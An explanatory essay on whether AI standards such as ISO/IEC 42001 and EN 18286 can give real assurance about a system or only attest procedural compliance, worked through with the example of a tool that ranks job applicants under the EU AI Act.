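# Can technical standards specify AI assurance rather than procedural compliance?

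## How standards, audits and certificates work

A technical standard is a document, agreed by experts in a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Some standards fix physical details, such as the dimensions of shipping containers or the layout of bank cards. Many others cover how organisations run themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known standards and have had a joint committee for artificial intelligence since 2017.

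Companies use AI standards partly to organise their own work and partly to persuade other people. An auditor checks the company against a standard, and the company gets a certificate, which it publishes on its website. It is less obvious what a customer can learn from the certificate about the AI system itself. Most AI standards set out what an organisation must do and record, while fewer set out what must be true of the system or how strong the evidence for it has to be. People disagree about whether a standard could demand good grounds for confidence in a system, and much of the answer depends on how standards, audits and certificates work.

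### An AI system that ranks job applicants

The example used throughout is a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance page, such a tool processes CVs, skills, education and past placements, compares them with a job description or earlier hiring data, and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters use the output to draw up a shortlist.

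Under EU law, the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The applicants have not bought the tool and may know very little about it.

The Commission's main worry is discrimination. A tool that learns from past hiring can repeat old patterns, and the guidance gives the example of women, men or people with disabilities being ranked low or left out of the ranking. Recruiters may overrule the tool, but its ranking is still a primary input to their decision. Suppose 600 people apply and the recruiter opens the top 40 files. If the tool marks down gaps in employment, someone who spent a year in hospital may be ranked 300th and passed over without any person deciding against them. More mundane failures include software dropping a foreign qualification it cannot parse, an employer using a tool built for sales jobs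 to hire nurses, and a provider updating the model a week after testing it.

### What a standard contains

*Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), which sets the drafting rules for ISO and IEC documents, reserves "shall" for requirements. A requirement states objectively verifiable criteria, and nobody who departs from them may claim conformity with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without excluding others. "May" gives permission. "Must" indicates a constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute.

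If a standard says "the provider should test the ranking for differences between women and men", a provider can skip the test and still conform. Changing "should" to "shall" makes the test mandatory for conformity. A "shall" requirement can't be vague, however. The Directives forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. They would also rule out "the ranking shall be sufficiently fair", because two competent checkers could look at the same data and disagree about whether the ranking met the requirement.

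The type of document also matters. An International Standard has reached consensus and formal approval. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but covers a subject on which ISO or IEC can't yet agree an International Standard, though they may later, perhaps because too few members voted for one or because the technology is still developing. Competing specifications on the same subject may coexist, but none may conflict with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report provides information, such as survey results or an account of the state of the art. It may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so there is nothing in it to conform to.

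Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists AI documents of all these types. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on AI management systems, is an International Standard. ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, on unwanted bias in classification and regression, is a Technical Specification, and ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, on environmental sustainability, is a Technical Report. The letters "TS" and "TR" are easy to miss, and a document's type doesn't indicate how much it has to do with safety or fairness. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, for example, is a full International Standard on concepts and terminology.

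Two committees write most of the AI standards. The international one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, Subcommittee 42 of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. ISO says it was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. Portail Qualité counted 44 standards published by SC 42 and 48 in development by July 2026.

The European committee is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two of Europe's recognised standards organisations. At the same date, it had published 18 documents and had 35 in development. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, JTC 21 adopts international standards from SC 42 and others, and writes its own to support European law and values. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and there is some dispute about who can afford to take part.

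### From requirement to certificate

Conformity means fulfilling a stated requirement of any kind. Conformity assessment means showing that the requirement has been fulfilled. ISO and IEC define the vocabulary in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17000, but the steps are easy to follow using the ranking company as an example.

The parties first agree on what will be assessed. The company might put forward version 3 of the ranking software or the way it manages its AI work. The scope can be so narrow that a certificate covers the development team in one city but not the team in another city that retrains the model.

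They then fix the requirement, which is a specific edition of a named standard, taken clause by clause. Next, someone collects evidence. An auditor reads records, interviews staff and watches people work, almost always by sampling. Out of 200 bias reviews on file, the auditor may pull eight. A laboratory runs the software on data and measures the output. The right method depends on the requirement. If a clause requires the company to keep a record of its bias reviews, the records are the evidence, and no one needs to run the software.

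To reach a decision, someone compares the evidence with each requirement, and the company normally gets time to close any gaps. In certification, the person who decides must not be the person who gathered the evidence. If the decision is favourable, the certifier issues a certificate that names the object, the standard and the scope. Management-system certificates also carry an expiry date, and the certifier returns at intervals to check that the system still meets the standard.

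A company can assess itself and declare the result, and a customer can assess a supplier. Certification, strictly speaking, is a statement by a third party that is independent of both. In accreditation, a national body such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany examines a certifier or laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent for particular tasks. The accreditation body assesses the people who assess the ranking software, not the software itself.

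Different rules apply to different objects, and the documents that come out at the end make different claims.

| Object | Standard that applies | What happens | What the document attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A certifier audits the organisation in two stages, returns each year and repeats the full audit in the third | The organisation runs a management system that conforms to a named standard, within a stated scope |
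| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certifier evaluates the product against product requirements, using tests, inspections or audits | The product meets the named requirements |
| A test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, methods and equipment | The laboratory is competent to carry out named tests |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17065 set rules for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17025 sets rules for laboratories. SC 42 has added ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets further requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

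People often confuse these documents. To prevent this, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from letting a client put its management-system mark on a product or its packaging, where buyers would take it for a statement about the product. People can also mistake a laboratory's accreditation for approval of the software it tests. Accreditation supports the measurement, and an accredited laboratory can validly report that the ranking software performs badly. An employer who wants to know how the tool treats disabled applicants should therefore ask for a test report on that point or a product certificate against a requirement that covers it, because a certificate for the provider's management system doesn't cover the tool's performance.

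### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract can create that obligation by referring to it. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives standards a role without making them compulsory. Articles 9 to 15 set general requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

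The European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards describe how a standard is developed and reviewed. The Commission sends a request, CEN and CENELEC draft the standard, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. Once the standard is finished, the Commission reviews it against the AI Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

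That publication gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. A system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, and a provider can show compliance by other means, though with more effort and less certainty. In its standardisation request, the European Commission limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so conforming to a standard on logging gives a provider no presumption about bias.

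So far the Official Journal lists only one harmonised standard for the AI Act. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, which covers the provider's quality management system. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so for about three months the finished standard carried no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, still listed only this one, with the rest in development. The standards on bias, datasets and human oversight are still drafts, so the provider of a ranking tool does not yet have a harmonised standard for how the tool treats applicants.

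The Act clearly covers the ranking tool. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission explicitly includes ranking tools. Software that only organises incoming CVs into a searchable database is not included, nor is software that schedules interviews.

Hiring systems are high-risk under the Act, but their providers assess compliance themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, they follow a procedure of internal control, with no notified body (an assessment body that a member state has designated under EU law). The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge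 whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which therefore rests on the provider's own assessment.

The provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, must have a notified body assess it unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. The provider of a hiring system needs no outside assessment whether or not it applies the standards, but applying them gives it the benefit of the shift in the burden of proof. The Commission has the power to require notified bodies to assess hiring systems later.

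None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late. The Commission had first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU, by August 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, list this delay as one reason for postponing the duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in Annex III, including the ranking of applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament timeline gives the same two dates.

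If a ranking tool is already on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. But providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

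## The difference between conformity and assurance

How much an employer or applicant learns from a ranking tool's conformity with a standard depends on what the standard requires and whether meeting it is a good reason to trust the tool.

### Two definitions

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" but leaves conformity with its ordinary meaning of fulfilling a requirement. An assessor can examine a product, process, person, organisation, set of data or claim, and may conclude that it does not fulfil the requirements.

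The definition of assurance comes from software engineering. An ISO/IEC subcommittee on software (not SC 42) developed *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025) with the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes standards. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. It specifies the limits within which the property must fall, the uncertainty allowed, and the conditions and period it covers.

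"This tool is fair" is too vague to be a claim in that sense. A usable claim is specific enough for someone to test and find false. It might be that, when German employers use version 3 to fill office jobs over the next twelve months, the share of qualified women who reach the shortlist will be no more than ten percentage points below the share of qualified men, with 95% confidence. "Qualified" here means that two experienced recruiters would consider the candidate qualified.

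The uncertainty matters as much as the limit. Suppose a test on 50 qualified women and 50 qualified men finds that the tool shortlists 46% of the women and 50% of the men. The gap is four points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval is about −16 to 24 points, so the true gap could be well above ten. If a test on 5,000 of each produces the same percentages, the interval is roughly two to six points. The estimated gap is the same, but the employer has much better grounds for relying on the tool. ISO/IEC/IEEE make this point in general terms and add that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need.

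A conformity assessor asks whether something meets requirements, while a person seeking assurance asks how good the grounds are for believing a claim. Sometimes the same work can answer both questions. For example, if the requirement is that the gap must not exceed ten points, and a competent laboratory measures it on enough people, a finding of conformity also provides assurance about something applicants care about.

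People in the field use "assurance" more loosely, which makes it easy to confuse with conformity. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a related standard, states that conformity assessment "can provide assurance to interested parties" by showing that requirements are fulfilled. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says conformity assessment underpins trust and confidence in products and services. Both statements are fair if the assurance is limited to the requirements assessed. For example, an audit against a requirement to keep records of bias reviews gives good grounds for believing that the company keeps those records.

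Even a thorough product test can miss flaws in the specification. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish confidence that a system matches its specification from confidence that the specification meets real needs. If the specification for the ranking tool omits the needs of disabled applicants, the software can match it perfectly and still rank those applicants unfairly.

### Rules about technology, performance and management

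A rule can aim at a good result without specifying it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies government rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules act on what the firm does, by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based rules act on the output, by setting a result and letting the firm choose how to reach it. Management-based rules act on planning, by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for dealing with them. They usually also require the firm to carry out the plan and document what it did.

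Coglianese and Lazer studied food factories and chemical plants, but their classification applies equally well to voluntary standards because it depends on what a rule specifies, not who wrote it. For the ranking tool, a technology rule might ban the software from using names and photographs. A performance rule might cap the gap between women and men. A management rule might require the provider to identify how its tool could discriminate, choose countermeasures and review them every year.

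Their main example of a management rule is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food-safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant identifies its hazards, finds the points in production where it can control them, sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, corrects deviations and keeps records. Inspectors had previously relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't detect microbes, and the plants varied too much for one prescribed method to suit them all.

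Coglianese and Lazer conclude from cases like this that performance rules work where a regulator can measure results cheaply, and that technology rules work where firms are similar and their methods change slowly. They argue that the case for management rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

Hiring software fits that last description only in part. Products differ and change quickly, which counts against prescribing a technology. But an employer who knows the applicants' sex can fairly easily measure the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women. Finding out whether the tool passed over the best candidate is far harder, because rejected applicants never get to do the job. So the argument for a management rule is strong for some properties of the tool and weak for others, and a standard can mix the types of rule. The Department of Agriculture did this for meat by adding limits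 on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to its HACCP rules. It did not rely on the limits alone, because inspectors can take only so many samples and meat sometimes leaves the plant before the laboratory results come back.

A management rule can be very detailed without requiring any particular result. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans they write. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more specific, listing eight matters that operating instructions must cover and requiring refresher training at least every three years. Inspectors can check compliance with the federal rule far more easily, but neither rule sets a target for the harm it is meant to reduce.

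### From a followed procedure to a safe system

When a company offers its certificate as a reason to trust its product, it relies on an argument with two premises:

1. The organisation follows the procedure.
2. Following the procedure reliably yields safe systems.
3. So the system is safe.

An auditor collects evidence for the first premise. The second is an empirical claim about cause and effect, and people who cite certificates seldom state it. Without it, the argument isn't valid in the ISO/IEC/IEEE sense, which requires that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Adding it makes the argument valid, though strictly "reliably" supports only the conclusion "probably safe". Someone must then show that the second premise is true, and an audit of one company can't do that.

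Suppose, for illustration, that an audit makes it 90% likely that a provider follows its procedure, and that 70% of the systems built under that procedure are safe. The chance that this system is safe is then 63%, leaving aside the possibility that it is safe for some other reason. Even a perfect audit would raise that figure only to 70%, because the remaining doubt is about whether the procedure produces safe systems.

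The first premise may also be weaker than it looks. Coglianese and Lazer report that when the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant HACCP violations in 44 of them, even though its inspectors were continuously present. In 42 cases the plant had not completed its hazard analysis. The inspectors could tell whether a plant was carrying out its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was sound.

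A plant or a software company can faithfully follow an incomplete plan. The ranking company's procedure might require a bias review but not mention disability. The reviewers might not know enough statistics to tell a real gap from noise. Or the company might prefer not to look for problems that would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms without a motive of their own may "simply go through the motions".

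For some procedures, the second premise is well established. Scientists have shown by experiment that heating milk to 72°C for 15 seconds kills the main disease-causing bacteria in it, so a dairy's temperature log is good evidence that the milk was safe when it left the heater. Heat works the same way whoever runs the plant, but the effect of a bias review depends on what the reviewers look for and what the company does about their findings. The best evidence on whether such procedures work would come from studies that compare the results of firms that follow them with those of firms that don't.

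### Four questions to ask of a requirement

A requirement is procedural if it calls for an activity to be carried out, assigned or recorded, and substantive if it calls for the system itself to have some property to a stated degree. Real clauses can be hard to classify, but four questions help. Does the requirement apply to the organisation or the system? Does it call for an activity or a property? Who sets the threshold that a measurement must reach for the system to pass? What evidence counts?

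The table applies the questions to five invented requirements for the ranking tool. "The gap" is the difference in shortlisting rates between qualified women and qualified men.

| Requirement | Object | Activity or property | Who sets the threshold | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider shall name a manager responsible for bias | Organisation | Activity | There is none | Appointment letter, interview |
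| The provider shall measure the gap for each release and keep the results | Organisation | Activity | There is none | Test reports on file, whatever the results |
| The software shall not use names or photographs | System | Property | The standard, which allows none | Inspection of the code and inputs |
| The gap shall not exceed a limit that the provider sets and records | System | Property | The provider | Test result, compared with the provider's limit |
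| The gap shall not exceed ten points in an independent laboratory's test on at least 5,000 qualified women and 5,000 qualified men | System | Property | The standard | The laboratory's report |

The requirement to measure the gap for each release is the easiest to misread. The provider conforms by running the test and filing the result, even if the tool does poorly, but the requirement looks like one on the tool because it mentions software and a measurement.

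The ban on names and photographs applies to the system itself, but it gives poor grounds for believing that the tool treats women and men alike, because software can infer an applicant's sex from a women's football club or a career break. Technology rules rest on a hidden premise just as procedures do, in this case that software without access to names can't discriminate. A substantive requirement provides assurance about the property it specifies, which here is not the equal treatment that applicants care about.

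The requirement for a laboratory test comes closest to a claim in ISO/IEC/IEEE's sense. It specifies a property, a limit and a sample large enough to keep the uncertainty small. But it doesn't cover age, disability or ethnic origin, or any kind of job the laboratory didn't test.

### Hard cases

The provider could measure the gap for every release, find 25 points each time, file the reports, discuss them at a quarterly meeting and record a decision to keep selling the tool. It would have conformed with the requirement to measure the gap and keep the results, but its records would provide strong assurance that the tool disadvantages women. A stricter procedural standard would require the provider to respond to bad results. But unless someone sets a maximum gap, a recorded decision to "monitor the situation" may count as a response.

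The reverse can happen too. A three-person company might sell a tool that treats women and men equally well but keep no records. It might even have followed a sound procedure, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, notes that procedures "can be documented or not". The company would fail an audit against any clause that calls for records, and an auditor would learn very little about its software from the failure. An employer still shouldn't rely on the tool, because nobody has shown that it is fair. A laboratory could supply some of the missing evidence by testing the software, but without records it would have much more trouble finding out where the training data came from or how last year's version ranked people.

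A duty to pass a test is harder to classify when the provider sets the pass mark. Like a substantive duty, it requires the system to have a certain property, but the provider decides how demanding that requirement is. A provider that sets its limit at 30 points, for example, will pass with a gap of 25. Even if the measurement is sound and the assurance genuine, the claim is so weak that an employer told only that the tool "passed" learns almost nothing. The employer also needs to see the limit and the reasons for it.

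In a note, CEN-CENELEC count an acceptable overall residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) as part of conformity with draft prEN 18228. Conformity therefore depends partly on a judgement about the system itself, so the standard is not purely procedural. But the provider sets the criteria for what is acceptable, so two providers with identical systems could reach different verdicts and both conform.

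### What counts as evidence

Under the same draft's definitions, "objective evidence" need not include much information about the system. CEN-CENELEC take their definition from ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management, which defines the term as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". The data can come from observation, measurement, testing or other means. Verification means using objective evidence to confirm that requirements have been met, and a note to that definition lists "reviewing documents" as one way to obtain the evidence. A record can be a document "providing evidence of activities performed".

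Under these definitions, the minutes of a bias review are objective evidence that the review took place. Relying on them is legitimate, and for some questions, such as where the training data came from, documents may be the best evidence. But a reader who sees "verified by objective evidence" may well assume that someone ran the software.

ISO/IEC/IEEE likewise count audit results as possible evidence, alongside tests, inspections and simulations. They also call for an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Someone who wanted to use the minutes to support a claim about fairness would have to write down why holding reviews makes the ranking fair, and others could then challenge that step.

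### Power's critique and the case for records

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power criticises this kind of checking more broadly, arguing that people's expectations of audits fit badly with what audits can do. He describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and attributes its growth to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations' internal control systems took on a public role, and they increasingly formalised their performance and made it auditable.

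An auditor who can't judge whether the ranking company's ranking is fair can still check whether the company has a fairness policy, a committee and minutes of its meetings. The company therefore has a reason to spend money on those. A year later, it might have excellent minutes but an unchanged ranking, even if everyone acted in good faith.

In a later chapter, *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the book with a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which producing the trail helps to shape the organisation that produces it. This influence could be good or bad. Engineers might come to favour work that leaves a neat trail, but an engineer who has to sign a report showing a 25-point gap might also refuse to release the software.

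The main reply to Power is that records make later checking possible. US juice rules require processors to keep their hazard analyses, test results and records of what they did, so that inspectors can judge whether the system is "properly implemented and effective". Without records, an inspector can judge only what happens during the visit. Similarly, if a rejected job applicant complains in June about a ranking from March, and the provider updated the model in April, nobody can reconstruct the decision unless someone kept the March model, the applications and the output.

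This is a good argument for keeping records, but it supports some records much more than others. An investigator can rerun a stored model on stored applications and measure the gap directly, but can use a fairness committee's minutes to check only that the committee met and what it decided. Both checks also require someone to visit and inspect. Coglianese and Lazer found that the US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and that in about half of those inspections the chosen product line wasn't running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork.

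The paperwork may also be wrong. A firm that expects a penalty for what its records reveal has a reason to falsify them, or to leave out any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to notice. Coglianese and Lazer point out that management rules are supposed to draw on what a firm knows about its own risks, but the hazards that only the firm can see are also the easiest for it to hide.

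## What the AI management-system standards require

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation makes policy, assigns duties, manages risk and reviews its own work. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. When a company claims to have a certified AI management system, it usually means one certified to this standard. A second standard, EN 18286, which the European committee JTC 21 wrote for the AI Act, followed in 2026. Neither sets a numerical performance threshold for AI systems, but both deal with the system itself more than critics sometimes suggest.

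### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow ISO's common structure for management systems, so a company that already follows ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security will recognise most of the headings.

Clause 4, on context, requires the ranking company to work out what affects its AI work, what role it plays (developing AI, using it or both, for example), and who has an interest in the results, including job applicants. The company then decides which of these parties' requirements its management system will address, and sets the system's scope.

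Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements specific to AI. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It must then assess its AI risks by a method that gives consistent and comparable results, estimating how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the company, individuals and society. The company chooses how to treat the risks, and a designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. Clause 6.1.4 separately requires an AI system impact assessment, which examines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The company must document the result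 and take it into account in the risk assessment. Clause 6 also requires AI objectives, measurable where practicable, and requires changes to the management system to be planned.

Clause 7 covers support, meaning resources, competent staff, awareness, communication and document control. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out what it planned. The company must repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and verify that its risk treatments are effective. If one isn't, the company must review it and update the plan.

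Clause 9 requires the company to decide what to monitor and measure, run internal audits and present the results to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct any nonconformity, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked.

Almost all of these are procedural requirements, but the duty to verify that treatments are effective comes close to a requirement on the ranking tool itself. If the company treats sex bias by removing names from CVs, someone has to check whether that made any difference. What counts as effective, however, depends on risk criteria that the company wrote.

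### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures an organisation can use to treat its risks. They fall into nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example for the ranking company |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that the ranking tool uses |
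| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on applicants |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate the ranking, and by what criteria |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set quality requirements for the hiring data and ensure that the data meet them |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell employers about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that people use a system as intended |
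| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the company and its suppliers |

An organisation that claims conformity must meet all the clauses, but it can leave out controls. It first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks its list against Annex A for any it has missed. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each one included or left out. The organisation can justify leaving out a control if the risk assessment showed no need for it.

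Suppose the ranking company leaves out the control on suppliers, saying it builds everything itself. An auditor who finds that the tool runs on a language model licensed from another firm can reject that reason. The company could more easily defend leaving out external reporting (a way for outsiders to report harm) by saying that employers already pass on complaints. Rejected applicants might disagree, since many don't know that software ranked them and so can't complain to the employer about it.

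The data-quality control is partly substantive because it requires someone to document certain properties of the data and requires the data to have them. The company again decides what to require. It could allow no more than 2% of records to lack a job title but set no requirement for how many women the data include.

### The supporting standards

Two guidance documents fill in parts of the scheme. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, adapts ISO's general risk guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, covers impact assessments, including when to carry one out, who should take part, what to record and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. Because both are guidance, a company cannot claim conformity with them, however closely it follows them. Neither sets a limit on how much harm to applicants is acceptable.

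ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 with rules on matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. These rules make it harder for a certifier to assign an auditor with no AI experience, but they don't give auditors a threshold for fairness, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set one.

### An audit of the ranking company

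The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's scope, policy, risk method and statement of applicability, and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, an industry guide, the length of the audit depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system.

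Suppose the company released twelve versions of its tool last year and the auditor picks three. For each, she asks for the risk assessment, the impact assessment, the test results and the approval. She interviews the engineer who ran the tests and the manager who accepted the residual risk, and checks that their accounts match the files. She may watch someone run a test, but she will probably not run her own, because she is auditing the management system.

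A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, including one that the company set for itself under the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. If one of the three releases has no impact assessment, the nonconformity is probably minor, provided the other two are in order. If none of them has one, the process is not working, and the auditor would normally call the nonconformity major. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it need only accept the company's plan to correct it, so a company can be certified before it has fixed its minor nonconformities.

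The auditor likewise judges the test results against the company's own criterion, which allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the shortlisting rates of qualified men and women. If a release shows a gap of 27 points and nobody reacts, the auditor can record a clear nonconformity because the company ignored its criterion. If the gap is 18 points, the company has met its criterion, and the manager's signature accepting the risk is in order.

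An 18-point gap could mean that the tool shortlists 50% of qualified men and 32% of qualified women. For every 1,000 qualified women, 180 fewer would then reach the recruiter than at the men's rate. Most people would call that unfair, and in many countries it might well be illegal. The auditor can question whether the company's 20-point limit fits its policy, especially if the company has promised equal treatment there. A determined auditor might then raise a nonconformity. But if the company has promised only to "manage bias responsibly", ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that she can compare with the company's limit.

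The commitment to meet applicable requirements covers discrimination law, so the auditor should check that the company knows about that law and has a way of complying with it. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit, and the certifier still does not rule on whether the ranking is lawful.

So a certifier can properly certify the company while its tool treats women badly, even if the company was honest and the auditor careful. The same could happen if the company never tested how the tool treats disabled people, or if it retrained the model the week after the audit. On retraining, the AIQI Consortium's guide reports that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent.

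A certificate can cover as little as a single department, according to the AIQI Consortium. A newly formed company may be able to get one before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of its procedures and governance. An auditor would then have few or no results to sample.

### The certificates of leading AI companies

Several large AI companies have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025, which it said covered its AI management system. Microsoft announced one in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

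Amazon and Microsoft named the services their certificates cover, so customers can check whether the product they buy is included. Anthropic's announcement instead described policies, testing, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities across its work on AI. Each certificate concerns how the company manages AI. A certificate covering Amazon's management of Bedrock does not assess the models customers reach through it, and an employer who built a ranking tool on one of those models would have to test the tool separately.

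### How EN 18286 came about

In early 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard, which would have tied it to the AI Act's presumption of conformity. That May, however, European Commission officials presented it as poorly aligned with the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the European committee JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the particular European context. It also took on a new project for a European quality management standard.

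The draft, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025. In an enquiry, national standards bodies vote on a draft and send comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* had just described how late AI standards could skip the formal vote that normally follows if the draft did well at enquiry. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version.

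The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed its vote because too few national members supported it and those members represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for members who wanted an answer reconsidered. The failed vote is better evidence of serious opposition than the number of comments, since comments range from punctuation corrections to objections in principle.

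The revised text then went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and this time the members approved it. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Official Journal citation followed in October.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes and giving consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. An assessor can check the processes, but consumers get those safeguards only if the processes work.

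### What EN 18286 covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. This must include, among other things, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and a framework that makes named managers and staff accountable. EN 18286 is meant to cover Article 17 comprehensively. Article 11 concerns the technical documentation of each AI system. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard has to connect the two articles by covering how the provider's processes produce that documentation and keep it up to date.

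In the October 2025 draft, which the committee revised before adoption, CEN-CENELEC define "quality" as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, quality also includes what customers expect. An employer might be very pleased with a tool that halves hiring time, but the time saved would not add to the tool's quality under the draft definition.

The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. For each essential requirement in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, it must choose whether to comply through harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solution. There is no harmonised standard on bias yet, so the ranking company must rely on another standard or its own method and be ready to defend the choice.

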